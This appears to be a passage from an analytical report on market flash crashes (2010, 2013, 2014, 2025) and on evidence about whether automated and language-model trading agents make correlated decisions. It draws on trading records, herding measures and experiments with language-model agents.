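| About 2:42 | The steep fall in the E-mini begins |
| 2:44:27 | Arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY breaks down |
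| 2:45:28 | The five-second pause begins |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Accenture falls to one cent and recovers |
| About 2:53:30 | The price gaps between the E-mini and SPY close |

*The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) examines the breakdown of arbitrage. US shares trade on about a dozen exchanges and several private venues. Normally, a large seller on one exchange reaches buyers on all of them, because arbitrageurs buy there and resell elsewhere. When arbitrage stops, the seller reaches only local buyers (Menkveld, 2017, *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*). In the model from the previous section, this increases price impact, and therefore the feedback gain, without any change in how the sellers behave.

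Their evidence comes from price differences between exchanges. These differences became abnormally large seconds before the crash for the E-mini, SPY and the 31 shares that crashed most heavily. In 3M, for example, quotes on the BATS exchange diverged from those on other exchanges just before the price collapsed. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen's summary of the research in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

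At the widest point, traders could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than SPY buyers were offering. Arbitrageurs can normally profit easily from such a gap, so they must have been unable or unwilling to trade on it. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the large seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling into this disconnected market, or roughly 2% to 6% of the sale's total value.

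The reason the arbitrageurs stopped is less clear. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), which uses full order-book data, suggests that they reached the position limits set by the firms that guarantee their trades. They would have been buying the E-mini and selling SPY throughout the fall, with no opposite flow to reduce either position. The paper also reports that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to Chicago prices, with the usual delay of seven or eight milliseconds, until the pause. A broken cable or similar failure is therefore unlikely to explain the initial breakdown. After the pause, the response disappeared until about 2:55.

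The breakdown did not start the E-mini's steep fall, which had begun more than two minutes earlier. It can help explain the last and worst part of the fall, as well as the uneven collapse of individual shares and the large seller's losses during the recovery. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

The case against the London trader, Navinder Sarao, concerns spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel so that others misjudge how much buying or selling is coming. Spoofing works because many traders and programs use the same order book as a signal, so a fake order can mislead many of them, as a fake headline can.

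Sarao's program placed large sell orders a few steps above the best selling price and kept moving them so that nobody would accept them. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on the day of the crash the program modified its orders more than 81,000 times and traded only 81 contracts. Before Sarao cancelled them, the fake orders amounted to $170 million to $200 million, or 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the book. In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) alleged that the program had run for more than two hours immediately before the crash and had contributed to the conditions that led to it. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

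According to the court's order, Sarao's fake orders contributed to an imbalance in the order book. That imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity, which together with other events contributed to the crash. Sarao agreed to these findings in a settlement, so no trial tested them.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the first part of that chain. On 34 days in 2010 and 2011, they measured how the price moved after large sell orders appeared at Sarao's typical distance from the best price. An extra 2,400 contracts, the usual size of Sarao's fake orders, was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. By comparison, the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. The effect was statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash.

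This is strong evidence that the fake orders did not push the price down directly, but weaker evidence that they did not make the market more fragile. An order that barely moves the price could still persuade some buyers to leave over two hours, and a market with fewer buyers has a higher feedback gain. The five-second measurements would miss that. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they can't rule out an effect like this, but they consider Sarao's trading an unlikely cause and think that the large sale and the day's nervous conditions are enough to explain the crash. Sarao withdrew the orders shortly before the steep fall, which is hard to reconcile with direct pressure but doesn't show whether the orders had already driven buyers away.

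Aldrich and colleagues found another possible signal in their data. Around the start of the crash, reports of some SPY trades began reaching the public data feed late, so traders saw increasingly outdated prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began labeling those trades as late, and the market recovered soon afterwards. Stale, contradictory prices would have given traders good reason to withdraw. But a rush of trading could also have delayed the reports, which would make the delay a symptom of the crash. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary. If it is correct, the five-second pause may deserve less credit for the recovery than it usually gets.

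Most of these explanations are compatible. In a combined account, the large sale gives prices the first push, price impact is high because the market is thin and traders are nervous, and it rises further when arbitrage fails. Spoofing is the hardest to fit in, because nobody has measured the effect it would need to have had.

### 23 April 2013: a false report

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The S&P 500 fell about 1% in roughly two minutes, a paper loss of some $136 billion. The index recovered within minutes, as the AP and the White House denied the story.

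The 2013 crash is unusually easy to interpret because the signal came from outside the market and was false. The shares were worth the same after the hoax as before it, so the whole fall was a mistake, whereas nobody could say how much of the day's fall in 2010 was a reasonable response to bad news from Europe.

Even so, investigators cannot tell from the price record alone how much of the fall was the first reaction and how much came from any loop that followed. By the formula in the previous section, a total fall of 1% could be a 1% reaction to the tweet with no feedback, or a 0.5% reaction that other traders doubled by selling because the price was falling (a gain of 0.5). The quick recovery rules out only a runaway loop. To separate the two effects, investigators would need to know which accounts were reacting to Twitter and which only to the price, or to give the agents the same text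 again without any price, as researchers have since done with language models.

The remedy in this case was to correct the false tweet. Traders who had sold on it had a reason to buy back once they knew it was false, and news of the hack reached them through the same channels as the hoax. This remedy was not available in May 2010 because there was no false statement to retract.

### 15 October 2014: no evident news

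Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 16 basis points and then climbed most of the way back. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so this was a flash crash in reverse, with the rising price drawing in more buyers. Weak retail sales figures had moved the market an hour earlier, but no comparable news came out at 9:33.

A joint staff report by five US agencies, published in 2015, found no single cause. High-speed firms trading with their own money accounted for more than half of the trading that day, and the order books had thinned before the sharpest move began. There was no outside news to react to, so traders were most likely responding to prices and order flow that they were moving themselves. This happened even though the government bond market is one of the largest and most liquid in the world. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest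 that such events may be part of a "new normal".

The agencies' results aren't directly comparable with those for 2010, because the joint report sorted firms by type of organization, while Kirilenko and colleagues sorted accounts by how they traded. A bank's fast trading desk could count as a bank in the joint report but as a high-frequency trader under Kirilenko and colleagues' method. The choice of method matters when asking whether similar programs, rather than similar companies, acted alike.

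### 2025: a headline and a wave of forced sales

Shares were falling heavily on the morning of 7 April 2025, days after President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs. A post on X then falsely claimed that a White House adviser had said Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500 gained more than $2 trillion in value within about ten minutes, then lost most of that gain after the White House called the report fake.

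Requiring agents to find a second source before trading would have helped little here. An agent that saw the claim on X, on CNBC and from Reuters had three sources, but all of them traced back to one error. Correlation among sources matters in the same way as correlation among agents.

The market's moves may also have helped the story spread. CNBC said it had shown the unconfirmed claim while following those moves. If the first buyers made the rumor look more newsworthy, they influenced the headline that later buyers read, so a headline that seemed to come from outside the feedback loop was partly a product of it.

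Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5%. The traders who bought on the false headline had correctly judged how much such news would matter, but they were wrong to believe the headline. A test of how well an agent interprets headlines would not have revealed that weakness.

The crash of 10 October 2025 began with real news, Trump's threat of an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Shares fell, but cryptocurrencies fell much further. Bitcoin lost more than 10% at its lowest point, and within a day exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions traders had financed with borrowed money.

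An exchange automatically sells a trader's holdings when the trader's own stake falls too low. Suppose a trader puts up $10 and borrows $90 to hold $100 of bitcoin, and the exchange requires a stake of at least $5. A 5% fall in the price reduces the stake to $5, and any further fall makes the exchange's program sell the bitcoin. That sale lowers the price, which brings the next trader to the limit. The news set off the first sales, but the price alone triggered the forced ones, so no correction or reassuring statement would have stopped them.

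Such a loop depends heavily on how the exchange measures the price. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token called USDe that is meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents, while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders had pledged the token as collateral, and Binance valued it at the price on its own market. The exchange closed positions because of a fall that existed almost entirely on Binance, and it later paid compensation. If it had used the average price across five equally weighted exchanges, the same 35-cent drop would have lowered the measured value by only seven cents. As with the E-mini in 2010, sellers on one market were cut off from buyers on the others, but on Binance the local price also triggered the next sales.

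Public figures for both 2025 events are mostly prices and totals from exchanges and data companies. They show when prices moved and roughly how much people sold, but they don't identify the accounts. As a result, they can't show how many buyers on 7 April were programs, or whether any of those programs ran on language models.

### The crashes that did not happen

Investigators choose to reconstruct days on which prices crashed, which limits what can be learned about risk from these cases. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013) list several market plunges with one large seller behind them. Three days after the crash of October 1987, index futures dropped by 20% at the open amid large sales that the press attributed to George Soros. In January 2008, during a worldwide fall in share prices, the French bank Société Générale was quietly selling billions of euros of futures that a rogue trader had accumulated.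 The list makes large, hurried sales a plausible cause, but it does not show how many sales of that size are not followed by a crash. Similarly, a list of flash crashes does not show how often a given kind of agent will cause one, even if the list includes smaller events such as the fall of the pound in October 2016.

Comparing the crash with days when prices didn't collapse helps test the proposed causes. The mutual fund company had made an earlier sale over more than five hours without a crash, which suggests that the pace of selling mattered more than the amount. Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled a record number of messages. Markets were under similar stress, trading was about as heavy, and prices followed much the same path through the afternoon, except that they didn't collapse. Heavy message traffic is therefore not enough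 to cause a crash. Order books were also about as lopsided on several days in late April and early May 2010 as on 6 May, but no crash followed, which suggests that the imbalance wasn't enough to cause one either.

Comparisons like these can weaken an explanation, but they cannot show what would have happened on 6 May without the sell program, or without the fast traders. Nobody can rerun the day, and investigators do not have the trading programs' code. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders that consume liquidity to slower investors. It reproduces a fall like the real one, but they acknowledge that other models could too.

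Language-model agents could leave better evidence if their operators kept the prompts, the inputs and the exact version of each model. An investigator could then give an agent the same inputs with the headline removed, or with the price held steady, and see whether it still sells. Repeating this for every agent would show how many sales depended on each signal, but not how the price would have moved, because the other traders would also have seen a different market.

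## Trading records: how alike automated traders behave

Trading records that cover many accounts over months or years include the ordinary days that crash investigations leave out. Researchers can use them to study how often automated traders act alike and whether this harms markets. Such records are scarce because exchanges and brokers rarely reveal which orders came from programs. The records used in the main studies of fast and automated trading end in 2011 or earlier, long before language models began to trade.

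### Currency programs that rarely traded with each other

Computer programs began trading in 2003 on EBS, an electronic platform where banks trade currencies. By the end of 2007, programs took part in about 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading and about 80% of euro-yen trading. EBS recorded whether a person or a program placed each order, and *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) used those records to estimate how similarly the programs traded.

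The researchers could not see individual programs or their strategies, so they looked at who traded with whom. Two programs that are both buying euros cannot trade with each other. If programs tend to buy at the same times and sell at the same times, they will trade with each other less often than expected by chance.

Suppose that in a market with $100 million of trades, programs post a fifth of all offers and accept a fifth of them. The middle column below shows the result if offers and takers meet at random. The right-hand column shows a market in which programs trade with each other half as often.

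| Who posted the offer / who accepted it | Random matching | Programs acting alike |
|---|---|---|
| Person / person | $64 million | $62 million |
| Person / program | $16 million | $18 million |
| Program / person | $16 million | $18 million |
| Program / program | $4 million | $2 million |

With random matching, programs and people both accept four times as much from people as from programs. R is the programs' ratio divided by the people's ratio, so here it equals one. In the right-hand column, programs accept nine times as much from people as from programs, while people accept 3.4 times as much, so R is 2.6. In the real data, R was above one on more than 95% of days for all three currency pairs.

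R has a weakness, which the right-hand column also illustrates. When programs trade less with each other, people do too ($62 million instead of $64 million), so people who all act alike could produce the same R. Chaboud and colleagues accept this but think the programs are the likelier cause. Market participants had told them that only a few strategies were in use in the early years. R was also highest for euro-yen, where many programs were chasing the same opportunity. (R is not a correlation coefficient, so it cannot go into the formula for the effective number of independent agents.)

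In triangular arbitrage, acting alike makes prices more accurate. Sometimes a trader can swap dollars for euros, euros for yen and yen back into dollars, and end up with more dollars. Programs that trade on such a gap between exchange rates also close it. Gaps worth at least a hundredth of a percent existed about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004, but only 0.03% of the time in 2007. Chaboud and colleagues found that more correlated program trading reduced the number of gaps.

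The evidence on volatility comes from a 2009 version of the paper, which covers 2006 and 2007. In a simple comparison, volatility was higher when there was more program trading, but volatile days may attract programs. Chaboud and colleagues therefore estimated the effect using the share of trading floors equipped for program trading. Installing the equipment takes months, so one day's volatility cannot affect that share. With this method, every estimate became negative, though most were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A typical month's growth in euro-dollar program trading would have lowered annual volatility from 6.82% to about 6.72%. The trading-floor figures were monthly, so two years of data included only 24, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

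The 2014 article concludes that the programs' similarity did not make the market work worse, "at least not on average". The 2009 version describes a very unusual day, 16 August 2007, when the yen jumped against the dollar at about 6 a.m. and again at about noon, New York time. Both times, programs as a group sold dollars aggressively, mostly to people, while the orders that people initiated were split almost evenly between buying and selling. Many investors had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy assets that paid more, and were rushing to repay. In the afternoon, people bought dollars and partly reversed the move.

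Programs that all trade to close price gaps push prices towards their correct levels, but those that all hold the same position with borrowed money can do so for months without incident and then all try to exit at once. Human traders can do this too. In October 1998, years before EBS admitted trading programs, the yen rose about 7% in a day as investors closed the same kind of position.

### The quant losses of August 2007

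A week before the yen jumped, hedge funds that choose shares by formula suffered larger losses than they had ever seen. These funds buy shares that their formulas rate highly and sell short those rated poorly, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Because they hold roughly equal amounts of each, market-wide rises and falls should barely affect them. The S&P 500 ended that week higher.

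The funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed the episode by simulating a simple strategy similar to theirs. Each day the simulated fund bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The strategy had earned an average of about 0.15% a day in 2006. From Tuesday 7 August to Thursday 9 August it lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86%, in total about 45 days of profit at the 2006 rate. On Friday it gained 5.92%.

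Borrowing turned this into a crisis. A fund with $8 of positions for every $1 of its own money would have lost about a quarter of that money in three days. It would have regained most of the loss on Friday only if it had kept its positions.

Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund began to close its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. It sold the shares it owned, which lowered their prices, and bought back the ones it had sold short, which raised theirs. Every fund with similar positions lost money on both. Some then cut their own positions, which caused further losses for the rest. This feedback loop, driven by losses, ran for days instead of minutes. The funds could have come to hold the same shares by using similar data and published research, without copying each other.

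Their follow-up, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007? Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data* (2011), used individual trades and five formulas that such funds commonly relied on. It places the start of the selling in July and identifies two bursts, one lasting 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the open until 1 p.m. A simulated market-making strategy lost money that week but was profitable before and after. Khandani and Lo suggest that market makers began to withdraw on 8 August.

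These conclusions are inferred from simulated portfolios, not from any fund's actual trades. Still, the timing of the losses is hard to explain without crowding. They hit strategies designed to be unaffected by overall market moves, came in a week without matching news about the companies involved, and then largely reversed.

The strategy earned 1.38% a day in 1995, nearly ten times as much as in 2006. Its returns fell as more money chased the same opportunities, and funds could maintain theirs only by borrowing more. Similarity therefore also made the funds gradually more fragile, well before anyone sold. A measure of how often they traded in the same direction would not have shown this, because the risk came from their holdings and debts.

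### Fast traders when many shares move together

In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) tested on a much larger scale whether fast traders withdraw when many shares are under pressure. They used Nasdaq records for 40 large stocks in 2008 and 2009, in which the exchange had marked the trades of 26 high-frequency trading firms. They divided the trading day into ten-second intervals and selected the 0.1% with the largest price moves, about 45,000 intervals.

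When a single stock made an extreme move, the fast traders on balance traded against it, buying while others sold or selling while others bought. When several stocks made extreme moves at once, the fast traders on balance traded in the direction of the move and added to the pressure. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that these firms had caused the moves.

Limits on total risk could explain the difference. A firm that may hold at most $10 million of shares can buy $1 million of one falling stock. If 20 stocks fall together, it reaches its limit after buying $500,000 of each, and it may have to sell if prices keep falling. Each firm is behaving prudently, much as the fast traders of May 2010 did when they kept their holdings small. An agent fleet could have the same weakness, so a test in which one stock falls would be a poor guide to how the fleet behaves when the whole market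 does.

The moves in this study were mostly mild compared with a flash crash. A trading day has 2,340 ten-second intervals, so one in 1,000 is about two per stock per day. Nasdaq grouped the 26 firms under a single label, so the data do not show whether they all changed sides together or a few large ones did. The list omits fast trading desks inside big banks because Nasdaq could not separate their trades from the banks' other business.

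### Price spikes faster than people can react

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) looked for crowding using only price data. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, they searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, in which the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction. They found 18,520 such crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day across the market.

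The distribution of sizes changed for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds, roughly the time a person needs to notice something and respond. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this limit programs interact only with one another. In their model, programs with so little time can use only simple strategies, and there are fewer of these than there are programs, so many programs inevitably follow the same strategy and trade together.

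The price data do not identify accounts, however, so we cannot tell from them whether more than one program caused a given move. A single large order can produce the same pattern. Suppose a stock trades at $20 and the order book holds offers to buy 100 shares at each cent below that. One order to sell 2,000 shares instantly fills 20 of those offers and lowers the price by 20 cents, or 1%, in 20 steps. That drop would count as one of the 18,520 crashes even if a person had placed the order manually.

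Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, found that this was common. In the four most volatile months of roughly the same period, they traced about two thirds of mini flash crashes to intermarket sweep orders. Such an order executes immediately on one exchange, at successively worse prices if necessary, without that exchange first checking for better prices elsewhere. They blame the rules that allow this, and the fact that trading is split among many exchanges, more than crowds of similar programs.

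Under their explanation, Johnson and colleagues' view could still be partly right. A large order moves the price this far only if the order book is thin, and fast programs may have thinned it by canceling their offers together. But the count records brief gaps in liquidity and doesn't estimate how often programs acted alike.

### A measure that counts buyers and sellers

With account-level data, researchers can measure similarity directly. The usual tool comes from *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices* by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992). For one stock in one period, it is:

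herding measure = |b − p| − the average |b − p| that chance alone would produce

Here b is the fraction of the stock's traders who were buyers, and p is the average fraction of buyers across all stocks in the same period. The second term is needed because small groups often split unevenly by chance.

Suppose that half of all traders are buyers, so p is 0.5, and that ten agents trade a stock. Eight sell and two buy, so b is 0.2 and the gap between b and p is 0.3. If the ten agents each decided by coin toss, the gap would average 0.12, so the score is 0.3 minus 0.12, or 0.18. If 80 of 100 agents sold, the gap would again be 0.3, but the coin-toss average would be only 0.04, giving a score of 0.26. The score is higher because such a lopsided split is far less likely to arise by chance in a larger group.

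Lakonishok and colleagues applied the measure to the quarterly holdings of 769 US pension funds from 1985 to 1989 and found an average of 0.027. This means that if 100 funds traded a typical stock, roughly 53 were on one side and 47 on the other. 100 agents with the weak correlation of 0.04 used in the theory section would score about 0.05.

Despite its name, the measure cannot distinguish herding from common response, because the formula uses only the numbers of buyers and sellers. In the example, the score is 0.18 whether all eight sellers read the same headline and decided separately or two sold on their own information and six copied them. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a fleet running on DeepSeek's model would score about 0.48 after the false headline, close to the maximum of 0.5, even though no agent saw another's decision.

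More precise timestamps help only a little. If six agents sell a minute after two others, they may be copying those sales, or they may have read the same headline later in their own decision cycles. To tell which happened, a researcher has to know what each agent read, or find accounts that received the headline but could not see the other sales.

A fleet can also score low when its agents act in unison. If 80% of agents sell in every stock, p falls to 0.2, the same as b for each stock, and the gap disappears. The measure detects crowding into or out of particular stocks but barely registers a sale of everything at once, which is when Brogaard and colleagues found that fast traders added to the pressure. Replacing p with the fleet's own long-run average would fix this. The measure also ignores trade size, so an agent that sells one share counts as much as one that sells its whole position.

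### Language-model agents in live markets

*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey published in November 2026, covers no studies that apply this measure to agents trading live. It also reports that research on how such agents might destabilize markets relies almost entirely on simulation. The data available from real markets are mostly rough estimates of how many agents there are and how much money they manage.

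The best figures come from Robinhood, which began letting customers connect agents in late May 2026. Each agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money deposited there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. Wang and Saxena give a figure of 150,000 for September, which is still equal to only about 0.5% of the 27.7 million customers Robinhood had in the summer.

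The amounts of money are smaller still. On an earnings call on 27 October, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said agent accounts held more than $250 million, and the chief financial officer, Shiv Verma, put the assets on the whole platform at nearly $400 billion. (Both figures are from a Chinese translation of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).) If there were still 150,000 agent accounts, they held about $1,700 each on average. Each of the 400 agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation held $30,000 of a single stock, for a total of $12 million. About 7,000 average Robinhood agent accounts would have to put all their money into the same thinly traded stock to match that total.

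Robinhood's agents alone are therefore unlikely to cause a crash of the simulated kind for now. But Tenev also said use was accelerating, and other companies are entering the market. Webull, Public.com and eToro offer related services, and Coinbase announced one in June, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*.

There are some reasons to expect these agents to be alike. Many small investors build theirs with little programming experience, and Wang and Saxena argue that most such agents end up using the same few free news and data feeds. Of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 use GPT-4 family models and all read past prices. Robinhood now offers agent trading inside its own app, so customers no longer need an outside tool. If many of them choose the built-in agent, their accounts may share a model and instructions as well as a broker. None of this measures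 how the accounts actually trade, and customers' different goals may make them trade differently, since one customer may ask for steady rebalancing while another tests a hunch.

Financial institutions appear more cautious. Breeden's remark that trading firms mostly keep autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks rests on a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that in November human traders still thought agentic traders were far off, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. Traders have an interest in believing that they are hard to replace. The Bank of England's October survey, with its figure of 2% for agents with broad autonomy, is stronger evidence, though it is not specific to trading.

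A few public contests record language models trading real money. In one, Alpha Arena, six leading models traded cryptocurrency contracts, and most lost money over a short season. Such contests compare different models, usually with one account each, so they cannot show what happens when a fleet of thousands of accounts runs on the same model.

A broker with agent accounts already has much of the data a proper study would need. It could calculate the herding measure for each stock, minute by minute, and compare agents with human customers who traded the same stock at the same time. Both groups would face the same public news, so a much higher score for the agents would suggest that they share something more, such as a model or a feed. To find out which, the broker would also need to know each agent's model, prompt and sources, because order records show only what an agent bought or sold and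 when. A provider may also update a model without the customer changing anything, so one agent's trades over a year may come from several models.

Even then, a broker would see only its own customers. Agents at Robinhood and Webull may read the same headline and sell the same stock within minutes of each other, but none of the studies in the November survey records how agents at different firms behave together in a live market.

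## Experiments on how alike language-model agents decide

Researchers running an experiment know everything each agent read, which trading records don't show. They can also ask a model the same question hundreds of times and change a single fact or name. Experiments can therefore show how alike models' decisions are, and why, before anyone studies how their trades would affect prices.

### A trading game with private clues

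An experimenter can tell copying from common response by giving people private information and seeing whether they use it. Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals*, did this with 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), had language models play the same game in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. Their revision, Hansen and Lee (2026), has the same title and main results.

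The players trade an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each player has a private signal, white or blue. The signal is white 70% of the time if the asset is worth 100, and blue 70% of the time if it is worth 0. Players also see the price and earlier trades. Before learning the color, each player states what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. A computer then picks one player to trade, and a market maker adjusts the price by a fixed formula. Asking about both colors makes copying easy to spot, because a player who would buy with either signal is ignoring it. If most earlier players bought, that player is herding.

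In one version of the game, everybody knows that there is news about the asset. If the first player buys, the market maker raises the price from 50 to 70, because a buyer probably had a white signal. A second player with a blue signal now has one piece of evidence each way, so they should value the asset at 50 and sell. Because the price always fully reflects earlier trades, each player's best choice is to follow their own signal.

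In the other version, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance of news and moves the price cautiously. A first purchase raises it only to 54. A player with a signal knows there is news, so they can infer more from the earlier trades than the price reflects. After enough purchases, a player can expect to profit from buying even with a blue signal.

Hansen and Lee ran both versions on four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro) and averaged the results.

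| Decision | People, news certain | Models, news certain | People, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on white, sell on blue | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade with either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Do nothing with either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
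| Sell on white, buy on blue | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee call buying on white and selling on blue "rational", and the models did this more often than people in both versions. A decision is a cascade if the trader would do the same thing with either signal. About 30% of people's decisions were cascades in both versions, while the models' rate was 10% when news was certain and zero when it was uncertain. None of the models' cascades involved herding, because when a model made the same trade with either signal, it traded against the crowd.

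People also rarely herded. Hansen and Lee estimate that people followed the crowd regardless of their own signal in only 5% to 6% of decisions. Most of their other cascades were refusals to trade or trades against the crowd. The models were therefore much better than people at using their own information, but their herding rate was only a few percentage points lower.

### Why the models ignored the crowd

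The models gave a reason for each decision, and these reasons suggest that most models didn't take the earlier trades into account. In one session with uncertain news, four earlier players had bought and one had sold, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 wrote that the asset was worth 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. Those values come from the signal alone. With the earlier trades included, the asset was worth 96 on white and 83 on blue, so buying was the profitable choice either way.

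The same omission explains the trades against the crowd. In the version with certain news, a run of sales had taken the price down to 15.52. One agent chose to buy even with a blue signal, because a blue signal by itself implies a value of 30. The sales were strong evidence that the asset was worth nothing, and the agent did not use it. (A model's stated reason may not be its real one, as Hansen and Lee point out, but here the reasons match the decisions.)

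Hansen and Lee then added a prompt that told the models when following the crowd was the most profitable choice. With uncertain news, the models now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the game's currency. Herding was the best choice in 82% of decisions, so they still missed many opportunities to herd.

This prompt gave the models an answer that theory can supply only because the game is so simple. No trading firm has such an answer for a real market. The result shows that models can herd when instructed to, but a firm's agents may not herd if they are told only to maximize profit. Hansen and Lee also told the models to act as a professional trader or a robo-adviser, made each lira worth a million pounds, and extended the game from eight rounds to 20. These milder changes produced almost no herding.

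Changing the colors had a much larger effect. With green as the good signal and red as the bad one, the models followed their signals in 99% of decisions when news was uncertain. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colors, the rate fell to 51%. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad. Llama 3 sometimes bought with either color. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four at reasoning, was unaffected.

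Each Claude 3.5 agent made this mistake independently, presumably because the model's training had tied green to rising prices too firmly for the instructions to override. A group of agents running on that model would have traded in the wrong direction at the same time, even without herding. All four models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may handle both the colors and the earlier trades better.

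### Agents that read the same documents

Every agent in the Federal Reserve game gets its own signal. Real trading agents often search the web or a document collection, and the search program adds the results to the model's prompt. If many agents use the same search service, they may all receive the same few articles.

In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Song (2026) varied the overlap between the documents that agents retrieved, from zero (none in common) to one (all the same). The agents traded on past cryptocurrency prices, minute by minute, with identical market data and fixed, cautious risk limits, and they could not communicate.

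As the overlap rose from zero to one, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. By the earlier calculation, this reduces the effective number of independent agents in a large fleet from 25 to 2.4. The agents' combined position also swung more widely.

Agents with no documents in common acted almost independently, even though they were watching the same prices. In this experiment, then, the agents became alike mainly through shared text rather than shared prices. Even when the agents shared all their documents, the correlation stayed well below one, so something else made them act differently, perhaps chance variation in the models' answers or differences in what each agent already held.

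Greater overlap did not make the agents systematically more profitable, so an owner who looked only at one agent's returns could not tell that the fleet had become more alike. Song calls the effect herding, but this report calls it common response because the agents could not see one another's trades. The prices were historical, so the agents' trades could not move them, and the correlation of 0.41 arose without feedback.

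### Whether better models agree more

Agents could also be alike without sharing documents, because AI companies train their models on overlapping text and in similar ways. Ross and colleagues tested this by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and the views of analysts. Each model answered each scenario five times, and Ross and colleagues averaged the answers. They then removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained and measured how strongly the remainders were correlated in each of the 21 possible pairs of models. (These remainders are the ones behind their floor on variance.)

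Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. This held whether capability was measured by MMLU-Pro, an exam in knowledge and reasoning, or by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Capability and shared provider together accounted for 58% of the variation in correlation among pairs using the exam scores and 48% using the votes. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that deploying models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures.

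The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data, and a standard significance test does not account for this overlap. There is even less evidence about providers. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. The study could easily miss a sizable effect of sharing a provider.

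Noise might explain part of the effect of capability on measured correlation. A weaker model may answer the same question differently each time, and averaging five answers removes only some of that variation. If two models had a true correlation of 0.8 but half the variance in each one's averaged answers were noise, their measured correlation would be 0.4. If stronger models answer more consistently, their measured correlation would be higher even if their underlying views were no more alike. This would still matter for a fleet, because more consistent agents running the same model also repeat one another's trades more exactly.

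The remainders include each model's reaction to the trend and to the analysts, so two capable models may have correlated remainders because both react sensibly, rather than because both make the same mistakes.

Forecasting tests also bear on whether models from the same provider behave alike. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares the errors of four Claude models and two Qwen models on questions from prediction markets. For events after the models' training data ended, the average error correlation was 0.75 between two Claude models, 0.56 between the two Qwen models, and 0.53 between a Claude and a Qwen model. In this test, models from one company do look more alike, at least for Claude. But the Qwen models were small, so the high figure for Claude could reflect capability as well as a shared developer. Neither these results nor the earlier ones can separate the two effects, so a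 firm that wants a varied set of models should probably measure how the candidates behave instead of counting how many companies made them.

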